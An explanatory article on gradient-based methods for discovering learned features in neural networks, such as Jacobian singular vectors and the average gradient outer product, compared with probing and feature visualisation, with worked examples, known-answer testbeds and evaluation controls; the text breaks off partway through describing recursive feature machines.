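# Gradient-based discovery of the features a neural network has learned, compared with probing and feature visualisation

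## What the methods look for, and what a gradient can show

Gradient-based feature discovery finds the internal quantities on which a trained neural network depends. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, called parameters, to produce the right output, but it does not specify what the network computes along the way, and nobody labels the intermediate results. Gradient-based techniques recover some of them by differentiation, which measures how much the output, or a later stage of the computation, would change if an earlier stage changed slightly. Two older approaches are probing, which trains a small model to predict a chosen property from the network's internal numbers, and activation maximisation, which synthesises an input to which a chosen part of the network responds as strongly as possible.

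### Activations, directions and features

A network processes its input in layers, and the *activation* at a layer is the vector of numbers computed there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) trains an image model to count objects. The model has 12 layers, each with 768 numbers for every patch of the picture. A *direction* is a unit vector in the space of activations. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, it could be h = (3, 4), and a direction could be v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product v·h = 5 measures how far the activation extends along v. Adding 2v to h gives (4.2, 5.6), which raises the dot product to 7 and leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

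A *feature* is a property of the input that the network computes and uses, though definitions vary. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third but said they were not much attached to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a feature both to predict a concept and to affect the network's behaviour. Their definition is the useful one for judging a discovery method, because a method can easily satisfy one requirement and fail the other.

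Many features correspond to single directions. In word embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. Other features need more than one direction. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) studies a small network trained to add integers modulo p, which represents an integer a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/p for a few values of k. The natural unit for each k is a plane, since a single direction captures only one of its two dimensions.

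Why look for directions at all, when one could inspect the coordinates one by one? In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, the coordinates often mean nothing in particular. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

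Attention moves information between positions, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If we multiply all these vectors by an invertible matrix M and build M⁻¹ into the weights applied to them, the network computes the same function in different coordinates. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word embeddings and say it also applies to the residual stream, so a search for features there has to consider every direction.

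### Choosing directions from the activations alone

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is the standard way to pick directions without labels. It finds the direction along which activations vary most over a dataset, then the most variable direction perpendicular to that, and so on. Suppose activations spread over ±10 along one axis and ±0.1 along another, and the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by zero. PCA still ranks the first axis top, because it uses only the activations and ignores what the network does with them.

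PCA also returns perpendicular directions, but a layer may represent more features than it has perpendicular directions, which is called *superposition*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in a plane, along unit vectors at 120° to one another. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three vectors are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and the activation is the same as when none is active. The arrangement is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning seldom active. Such arrangements can arise in training without being built in. When Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions, it kept the two most important at right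 angles and dropped the rest as long as features were dense. At 90% sparsity, it arranged all five in a pentagon. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons that respond to several unrelated things can arise without it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is designed to separate features in superposition. It approximates each activation h as Dz, where D is a dictionary with more columns (directions) than h has coordinates and z is mostly zeros. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖h − Dz‖² plus a penalty on the size of z. In the three-feature plane, an ideal SAE would learn the three vectors at 120° and return z = (1, 0, 0) for the first feature, whereas PCA could return at most two directions. But the training objective has no term for what later layers do. The dictionary is also unstable. Barez and colleagues report that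 two SAEs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their features.

### Gradients, Jacobians and singular vectors

Differentiation brings in the part that PCA leaves out. Let f be one number the network produces, such as the logit of a particular answer, viewed as a function of an activation h with d coordinates. The *gradient* ∇f = (∂f/∂h₁, …, ∂f/∂h_d) lists how fast f changes with each coordinate. For a small step ε along a direction v,

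f(h + εv) ≈ f(h) + ε ∇f·v.

Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. If the quantity of interest is a vector g, such as the activation at a later layer, the gradients of its components form the rows of a matrix, the *Jacobian* J, with entries J_ij = ∂g_i/∂h_j. Then g(h + εv) ≈ g(h) + εJv.

The *singular value decomposition* extracts from J the directions that matter most to it. Take

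J = [3 0; 4 5],

with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). A unit step along the first coordinate produces the change (3, 4), of length 5. A unit step along the second produces (0, 5), also of length 5. Coordinate by coordinate, the two look equally influential. Yet a unit step along (1, 1)/√2 comes out with length √45 ≈ 6.7, and one along (1, −1)/√2 with length √5 ≈ 2.2, a third as much. These two input directions are the right singular vectors of J, the lengths are its singular values, and the normalised results, (1, 3)/√10 and (3, −1)/√10, are the left singular vectors. Both pairs are perpendicular. No unit step does better than the first singular direction or worse than the last. The procedure is the same for a Jacobian with thousands of rows.

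Because singular vectors are perpendicular to one another, they share PCA's limitation under superposition. A plane can have only two of them, even if the network represents three or more features in it, and each may be a mixture of features.

A direction's importance depends on how much the activations vary along it as well as on its stretch. Suppose that over a dataset the activations vary with standard deviation 10 along (1, −1)/√2 and only 1 along (1, 1)/√2. PCA ranks the first direction highest, and the Jacobian ranks the second highest. The first direction has the smaller stretch but causes more of the variation downstream, about 22 units against 6.7. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that a direction selected from an averaged Jacobian may account for arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the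 activations. A very sensitive direction along which activations hardly ever move is a property of the network, but it may not correspond to any feature of the data.

A gradient is also local, so it can be zero at some inputs even for a feature that the function depends on. If f = h₁h₂, then ∂f/∂h₁ = h₂, which is zero at every input where h₂ is zero. Whether averaging over many inputs helps depends on which quantity is averaged. If h₂ is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half, the mean gradient for h₁ is zero, but the mean *squared* gradient is 1. The gradient methods differ largely in what they average.

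### Present, used, most exciting

People who ask what a network "represents" may want to know what information is present in an activation, what information the network uses, or what input activates a given unit most strongly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network, small enough to check by hand, in which these three questions have different answers. The network takes integers i, j and k. Its hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k, and the output copies the middle unit.

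A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, so the unit contains that information. But the gradient of the output with respect to the three hidden units is (0, 1, 0), so the network does not use that copy, and overwriting it with any number leaves the output unchanged. Activation maximisation would correctly show that the first unit is most active when i and j take their largest permitted values, whatever the value of k, but not whether the unit affects the output.

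The same gaps appear in trained networks. Huang and Chang probed their counting model for the number of objects in a picture, and also transplanted activations between pictures to test whether the predicted count changed accordingly. In the final layers, probes on the patches containing objects were more than 90% accurate, but transplanting those patches had no effect. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly but the transplants flipped the prediction. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a language model that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe detects this attribute most easily at layer 8, but the attribute only begins to have a causal effect near layer 36. Probe accuracy can therefore overstate or understate how much the information in a layer affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes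 that researchers should remove or alter the information, which is called an *intervention*, and observe what happens downstream.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) directly compares gradients with probes as guides to which features a model uses. It ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE by their alignment with a truthfulness probe in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and again by the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False). The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups shrinks to 12% against 8.5% when the features are ranked on one half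 of the data and tested on the other. The gradient therefore adds information to the probe, but less than the first results suggest.

A gradient is best read as a prediction of the effect of a small intervention. The prediction can be wrong for a large one, and a zero effect need not mean that the information is unused, since the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

Activation maximisation also uses gradients, but it computes them repeatedly and with respect to the input. In the version that *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* applies to model neurons, the search starts from random noise and changes the image to increase the response, while an extra term keeps the result within a suitable range of images. The result is one extreme input, which may not represent ordinary inputs well. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*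 found that for some retinal cells, the direction of the small change that most increases the response depends on the starting image, so no single best stimulus can describe these cells.

### What "without labels" leaves in

For discovery, a method counts as working without labels if it needs no examples annotated with the concept it is meant to find. A probe for truthfulness needs statements marked true or false, whereas PCA, SAEs and most gradient methods need no such annotations. The network itself may well have learned from labelled data, as the counting model did.

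Gradient-based methods still involve many human choices, including the dataset, the layer and the output to differentiate. A feature that never varies in the dataset will not appear. *U-Space* (2026), which fits a Jacobian-based readout on unlabelled prompts, fixes the layer in advance at two-thirds of the network's depth. The choice of output can supply nearly as much information as a label would. Differentiating logit(True) − logit(False) already specifies which distinction to look for, whereas the Jacobian between two layers is not specific to any answer.

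Finally, a direction comes without a name, though a person may supply one after looking at the inputs that score highest along it. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, takes names from the model's vocabulary, with one direction per token, so its basic form has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. Researchers may also use labels to evaluate the result. Lin extracts candidate features from a language model without labels, then compares them with a separate list of grammatical properties.

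### What one can differentiate

The gradient methods differ in what they differentiate and with respect to what. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) uses the gradient of an output with respect to the input. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) defines it as a d-by-d matrix for any differentiable predictor with d inputs, and *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) applies the same construction to the input of any layer. Unlike the others, the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) differentiates the output with respect to the parameters. It compares these gradients between pairs of inputs, so its eigenvectors assign a number to each input in the dataset and are not directions in activation space.

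| Derivative | What it contains | What a large value means | Methods that start from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (or one unit) by input, ∂f/∂x | One number per input coordinate | A small change to the input moves the response | AGOP at the input; activation maximisation |
| Output by activation, ∂f/∂h | One number per coordinate of the activation | A small change at that layer moves the output | AGOP at a hidden layer |
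| Later layer by earlier layer, ∂h_m/∂h_ℓ | A matrix, the Jacobian | A change at layer ℓ is still large at layer m | Singular vectors; Jacobian lens; searches for influential perturbations |
| Output by parameter, ∂f/∂W | One number per parameter, for each input | A small change to that parameter moves the output for that input | eNTK |

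## Setting up a test whose answer is known

Gradient methods return directions, or scores for each input, on any network, even one with random weights, so output alone is not evidence that a method has found features. In a language model, a person can often find a plausible explanation for the inputs that score highest along a direction, but there is no independent way to check it. It is safer to test the method first on a network whose features are already known by other means.

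Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that an indirect measure can be misleading. They generated artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 planted directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, normally considered a reasonable reconstruction. But one of these three matched only 3 of the 3,200 planted directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth kind recovered 99.9% of the planted directions.

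### Modular addition

The best-understood trained testbed is a small network that adds two integers a and b modulo P, returning the remainder of a + b after division by P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer does this for P = 113. The transformer places the integers around a circle and adds their angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/P.

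1. The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, maps a to cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b to cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers form products of these and combine them:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c the score
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
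 and add up the scores from several frequencies. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, this step is linear.

Take P = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, each integer is worth 72°. Then a sits at 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and b at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809 and a sine of (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. That is the point at 144°, or twice 72°. The readout then gives these scores:

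| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| k = 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding a second increases that answer's lead over the runner-up from 0.69 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter much more for P = 113, because any single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015.

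Nanda and colleagues found significant weight at six frequencies in the embedding, but later layers made real use of only five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each of the five gives two directions in the space of MLP activations, a cosine and a sine, for ten in total. These reference directions are computed by taking the Fourier transform of the matrix from MLP neurons to logits along its output axis and keeping the components at the five frequencies. Interventions confirmed the result. When the researchers kept only the part of the MLP activations in the ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed only that part, the loss rose from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess.

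A simpler network tests whether a method can distinguish information the network uses from information that is merely present. Lin's first network is an MLP that squares its hidden units. Squaring a sum produces a product, because (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y². Since 2cos(α)cos(β) = cos(α+β) + cos(α−β), the squared units contain waves in a − b as well as in a + b. The a − b waves cancel at the output, so a method that measures use should rank them below the a + b waves.

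The reference analysis has to be repeated for every network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer MLPs learn all the available frequencies, one-layer transformers learn far fewer, and changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. The choice of basis can also mislead the analyst. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks seemed to need every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to a Fourier transform suited to addition. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so 3 = 2³ and 4 = 2², and multiplying 3 by 4 amounts to adding the exponents 3 and 2. A basis built on those exponents gives a sparse embedding and shows that the network is doing addition.

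### Planted features and compiled programs

In a toy superposition model like that of Elhage and colleagues, the experimenter chooses the features and reads their directions off the weights. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scales this up to 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions and adds some of the complications of real data. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a parent feature is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The best SAEs detected the planted features with an F1 score of about 0.88 (F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1). Probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974, so most of the shortfall comes from the SAEs, not the data.

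This benchmark generates activations without a network, so there is nothing to differentiate. Testing a gradient method on it would require adding a function whose output depends on only some of the planted features. This would also provide a check that SAE benchmarks lack, since a good gradient method should not find the features that don't affect the output.

Compiled networks perform a computation that can be differentiated. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that translates programs in a small language called RASP into transformer weights. The compiler lists the program's variables and the values each can take, then turns operations on single positions into MLPs and operations across positions into attention heads. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to the others. One example program computes, at each position,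 the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input, one holds whether the token is an "x", and one holds the fraction.

Such a network is an easy and rather unnatural test. Most of its weights are zero and none of its features are in superposition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that its attention is also hard, meaning that each position is either fully selected or ignored. A small change to an activation rarely changes which positions are selected, so the gradient through the selection is close to zero even when the answer depends on that selection.

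Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, avoid some of these problems by training ordinary-looking transformers to follow known programs. They run the network on one input, replace one component's activations with those from a second input, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's after the same swap. They also swap components that have no role in the program and penalise any change in the output, since the network could otherwise do part of the computation there. The collection has 86 transformers, and the 2026 work on equivalent interpretations uses it alongside 121 RASP programs. However, the known answer identifies only the attention head or MLP that holds a variable, not the direction within it. Each network also performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition.

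Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare ways of finding the components that matter. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a swap from a gradient at one point, did poorly. A version that averages gradients along a path between the two inputs was competitive with the best method, which performs the swaps instead of estimating their effects. This fits the earlier point that a gradient predicts small changes better than large ones.

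### Triggers, hidden states and grammatical tags

A planted trigger is a pattern that a network has been trained to respond to in a special way, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text. The experimenter knows the trigger and the response, but training determines which internal directions connect them. The natural behavioural test is whether the method's proposed input or perturbation produces the special response.

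For some sequence tasks, probability theory specifies what an ideal predictor must keep track of. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, train transformers on the output of hidden Markov models, processes that emit a token each time they move between hidden states. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry (i, j) is the probability of emitting token x and moving to state j, given state i. An observer who assigns probabilities η (a row vector) to the states should, after seeing x, update to

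η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. One of their examples emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Call the states Z (about to emit 0), O (about to emit 1) and R (about to emit the random digit), and start at ⅓ each. A 0 could have come from Z, with probability ⅓, or from R, with probability ⅓ × ½ = ⅙. The process is now in O with probability ⅔ or Z with probability ⅓. A second 0 can only have come from Z, so the process is certainly in O and a 1 must follow.

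We know these beliefs exactly for every input but must still find where the network represents them. Shai and colleagues did this by linear regression from activations to beliefs. For a process with three hidden states, they found a plane in a 64-dimensional residual stream where the activations reproduce the fractal the theory predicts. They fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the fractal. For another process, the beliefs were missing from the final layer and appeared only when the researchers concatenated the activations of all layers, so a test confined to one layer can fail for reasons unrelated to the method. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports the same geometry in recurrent networks.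 However, the regression is itself a probe, so it shows only that the beliefs are present.

Grammatical tags are a weaker standard, but they are available for real language models. Lin collected 1,024 passages from simple stories, 128 for each of eight parts of speech. An automatic tagger labelled the word the model predicted next, both by part of speech and by properties such as tense and number. The tags are independent of the method under test, but they record grammarians' distinctions, and the model may have learned different ones. If a method finds no direction for determiners, the method may have failed, or the model may have no such feature.

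### Scoring the match

For a single direction v and a reference direction u, the usual score is the absolute cosine,

|v·u| / (‖v‖ ‖u‖),

which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores sign, since v and −v define the same line. For a method that scores inputs instead of returning directions, the same formula works on vectors with one entry per input. With many directions on both sides, one can either give each reference its nearest match or pair them off one to one. Nearest matches allow one returned direction to take credit for several features, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the pairing with the highest total.

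To compare subspaces, let U and V be matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the returned and the reference subspace, with k and m columns. The squared-Frobenius overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)².

The overlap between two subspaces of dimensions k and m is at most the smaller of k and m, which it reaches when one subspace contains the other. Two random subspaces of an N-dimensional space have an expected overlap of km/N. Lin compares 56 eigenvectors with families of 28 waves, all defined over the 29² = 841 possible input pairs. The maximum overlap is therefore 28, and the chance level is 56 × 28/841 ≈ 1.86, close to the 1.8 that Lin measured for random vectors. Adding eigenvectors can raise the overlap but never lower it, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing k.

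With yes-or-no labels, such as grammatical tags, the standard score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one:

AUROC = (number of positive–negative pairs in the right order) / (n₊n₋),

where n₊ and n₋ count the positives and negatives. A useless score gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1. An unlabelled method returns many candidates, so the tester picks the best candidate for each tag, which introduces a bias. Lin had 25 directions at each of 18 layers, or 450 in all, each usable with either sign. Suppose all 450 were independent noise. In half of the dataset, a part of speech has about 64 positive and 448 negative examples, and the AUROC of a useless score then has a standard deviation of

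√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12n₊n₋)) ≈ 0.039.

The best of 450 would typically have an AUROC of 0.62, about 3.2 standard deviations above chance. For a rare tag with 15 positives in that half, the best would reach 0.74. Lin avoids this inflation by choosing the direction and its sign on one half of the data and reporting the AUROC on the other, where the expected score of noise is 0.5.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the direction. The swap described above can be restricted to a subspace. If V has perpendicular unit columns, the new activation is

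h′ = h₁ + VVᵀ(h₂ − h₁),

where h₁ and h₂ come from two inputs. It takes its component in the subspace from the second input and everything else from the first. The success rate is the fraction of trials in which the output becomes what the known algorithm predicts. Gupta and colleagues also measure how often the output stays the same when they swap components that should not matter. Without that second figure, a method could score well by returning the whole activation space.

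### Controls

| Control | Procedure | What follows if it scores as well as the method |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | Draw as many as the method returned and select among them in the same way | The number of candidates explains the score |
| Untrained copy | Run the method on the same architecture with fresh random weights | The structure comes from the data or the architecture and not from training |
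| PCA | Give it the same inputs, layers and number of directions | The gradients add nothing to the variance of the activations |
| Shuffled labels | Reassign the reference labels among inputs at random and repeat the selection | The selection or fitting produces the score by itself |

The first control is still needed after splitting the data, because a random direction in activation space can pick up some of the signal. Suppose a tag shifts the activations by five standard deviations along one direction of a 640-dimensional space, with equal noise in every direction. A single random direction picks up only about a twenty-fifth of the shift. The best of 450 picks up roughly an eighth, which gives an AUROC of around 0.65 even on new examples. Lin compares the results with PCA and with 0.5, but a set of 450 random directions would be a harder baseline to beat than 0.5.

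The untrained copy matters most for gradient methods, because their output reflects the inputs and the architecture even before training. For example, Lin found some of the expected waves at initialisation. Modular addition allows a stricter version of this control. Early in training, at about epoch 1,400, Nanda and colleagues' transformer had memorised its training examples but did not yet use its final frequencies. If a method identifies those frequencies as important at that point, its output does not reflect what the network is doing.

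Korznikov and colleagues applied a similar control to SAEs on language models. They fixed parts of the SAE at random values, or kept its directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest. These versions scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on an automated test of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and about the same on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

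### The right subspace and the right axes

A perfect subspace overlap doesn't show which directions inside the subspace are the features, because the overlap stays the same if we rotate the columns of U among themselves. In the P = 113 network, a method could score 10 out of 10 by returning ten directions that span the right space, even if each direction mixes all five frequencies. This method would have narrowed the search from 512 dimensions to ten, but it would not have separated any of the features.

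How far the separation should go depends on the features. For modular addition, it should stop at the five planes, because the cosine and sine axes within each plane are arbitrary, since the circle could start at any angle. In the modulo 5 example with k = 1, suppose the first input has sum 2 and lies at (−0.809, 0.588), and the second has sum 4 and lies at (0.309, −0.951). Replacing both of the first input's coordinates with the second's changes the answer to 4, as predicted. Replacing only the first coordinate gives (0.309, 0.588), which is nearest to the angle for 1, the sum of neither input.

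In other cases the individual axes matter. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) considers a network that represents rock, paper and scissors by three vectors at 120° in a plane, and heads and tails by two opposite vectors on a line perpendicular to it. If the columns of W are these five vectors, WWᵀ has eigenvalue 2 along the line and 3/2 in every direction of the plane. Its eigenvectors therefore separate rock, paper and scissors from heads and tails, but they don't separate rock, paper and scissors from one another, because any two perpendicular vectors in the plane can serve as eigenvectors.

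A high cosine doesn't rule out this failure. Every direction in that plane lies within 30° of the line through one of the three vectors, so even a random direction has an absolute cosine of at least 0.87 with some feature and would pass the 0.8 threshold that Korznikov and colleagues used in 100 dimensions. Showing that a method has found the axes therefore also requires comparing its directions with random ones drawn from the recovered subspace.

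### Testing the score itself

Data with known structure can also show that a score is wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) applies versions of some measures used to rank SAEs on language models to *SynthSAEBench* data, where the right ranking is known. The comparison includes an oracle that contains the true directions and returns the exact strength of each feature. The oracle scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal, which measures how well deleting a few SAE features removes a bias from a probe. Targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting features damages one probe but not the others, had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the recovery of the true directions at its standard setting.

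Scores from sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a handful of SAE features, correlated much better with the known answer, at 0.49 to 0.76 for single planted features. But accuracy saturated with 16 features per classifier, exceeding 99% for almost every trained SAE even though the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the planted ones varied from 0.56 to 0.79.

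## Averaging products of gradients over a dataset

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines the gradients of an output over a whole dataset into one matrix. Its top eigenvectors are the directions along which small changes move that output most. For an output f and a layer with d coordinates, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on n inputs and record the activation xᵢ at the layer each time. For the first layer, xᵢ is the input itself.
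2. Backpropagate from f to get the gradient ∇f(xᵢ), a column of d numbers.
3. Multiply the gradient by its own transpose. This outer product is a d × d matrix whose entry in row u and column v is (∂f/∂x_u)(∂f/∂x_v).
4. Average the n matrices: G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
5. Take the eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues.

For any unit direction v, vᵀGv is the mean of (∇f·v)², the squared slope of f along v. The top eigenvector of G is the direction that maximises this mean. If f has several outputs, G is the sum of their matrices.

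Take f(x) = (w·x)² with w = (0.6, 0.8) and inputs from a standard normal distribution. The gradient is 2(w·x)w, which is 1.2w at x = (1, 0) and −1.2w at x = (−1, 0). Such pairs cancel, so the average gradient is zero. The outer products at the two points are both 1.44wwᵀ and do not cancel. Since (w·x)² averages 1,

G = 4wwᵀ = [1.44 1.92; 1.92 2.56].

Its only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue is w, with eigenvalue 4. PCA finds nothing here, because the inputs vary equally in every direction.

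*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) interprets the diagonal entries of G as the importance of each coordinate and the off-diagonal entries as the similarity between the gradients of two coordinates. In this example, the off-diagonal entry, 1.92, is the largest the diagonal allows, which shows that f depends on a single combination of the two coordinates. The diagonal alone would suggest two separate coordinates of moderate importance.

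For images, people often keep only the diagonal of G to save memory. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) puts the diagonal at about 600 KB for a 224 × 224 colour image, whereas the full matrix would need about 90 GB. But we can find the eigenvectors of G without building the full matrix. If we stack the gradients as the rows of an n × d matrix, the right singular vectors of that matrix are the eigenvectors of G, and its squared singular values divided by n are the eigenvalues.

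### From regression to networks

The method comes from statistics, where it is used to find the few combinations of many variables that determine a response. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, describe the standard model, y = h(Ux) + noise, where U has r rows and r is much smaller than d. By the chain rule, every gradient of h(Ux) is a combination of the rows of U, so G has at most r non-zero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors lie in the span of those rows. Some older estimators averaged outer products of gradients, while others averaged the gradients themselves, which fails for functions like (w·x)². Researchers working on dynamical systems and computer simulations call the directions along which a function varies the *active subspace*.

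Statisticians have to estimate the gradients of an unknown function from data, but backpropagation gives a trained network's gradients exactly, so G accurately describes the network on the chosen inputs. The directions the network is sensitive to may not be the ones that matter for the task, though even a network that predicts badly may have found the ones that do. Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with kernel ridge regression, which predicts from similarities to the training examples. If the target is a polynomial of degree 4 in d variables, accurate prediction takes on the order of d⁴ examples. But if the polynomial's quadratic part involves all r relevant directions, the top eigenvectors of G recover the subspace they span from slightly more than d² examples. The proof assumes inputs whose coordinates are all ±1 and a subspace that isn't concentrated on a few coordinates.

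*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) gives a less favourable case with Gaussian inputs. In this case, the true directions' share of the sum of G's eigenvalues goes to zero, even when G is averaged over unlimited fresh inputs. The top eigenvectors could still match the true directions. For example, if one true direction has eigenvalue 4 and a thousand other directions have 0.1 each, the true direction has only about 4% of the total but still has the largest eigenvalue.

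### The neural feature ansatz

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* connected the AGOP to a network's weights. If a layer multiplies its input by W, then vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv, so WᵀW records how strongly the layer responds to each input direction. The *neural feature ansatz* is the conjecture that in a trained network

WᵀW ∝ Gˢ,

where G is the AGOP with respect to that layer's input and s is a positive power. The original statement had no power, and later work usually takes s = ½. If the ansatz holds, a layer amplifies the directions that most affect the output, and one can read these off either the weights or the gradients.

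The original work trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. The median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. For four attributes of faces, such as smiling, the first-layer correlations ran from 0.970 to 0.998. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, extended the test to image networks that apply the same filters to every patch of a picture. They took gradients with respect to patches and found correlations above 0.9 in every layer of AlexNet and VGG13, two standard networks trained on ImageNet. The research group has also applied the idea to language models, including GPT-2, according to UC San Diego's *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*

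In the face experiments, one network detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but the diagonal of G was largest at the eyes. When the researchers replaced the lips in every test picture with those of one person, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points. When they replaced the eyes instead, it fell by 27.2 points, to slightly above chance. The AGOP had revealed a feature that the network used but that researchers would probably not have thought to label.

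The correlations are hard to interpret because W appears in both matrices, which makes some agreement automatic. By the chain rule, G = WᵀKW, where K is the AGOP with respect to the layer's output before the nonlinearity. To measure how much agreement is automatic, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, took a network with a correlation of 0.93 and replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The correlation dropped to 0.53. Agreement can be higher than this even before training. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, report a five-layer linear network in which the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the appropriate power of G was 0.915 before training and 1.000 after it.

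### Recursive feature machines

If networks learn features by amplifying the directions that G ranks highest, a model with no hidden layers should be able to learn features the same way. The *recursive feature machine* (RFM) does this for kernel regression. An ordinary kernel measures the similarity of two inputs with a fixed formula. The RFM adds an adjustable matrix M to the formula, giving kernels such as k(x, z) = (xᵀMz)² or a function of the distance (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

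1. Start with M equal to the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike.
2. Fit the kernel regression: solve for weights α such that f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) matches the training labels.
3. Compute the AGOP of f over the training inputs.
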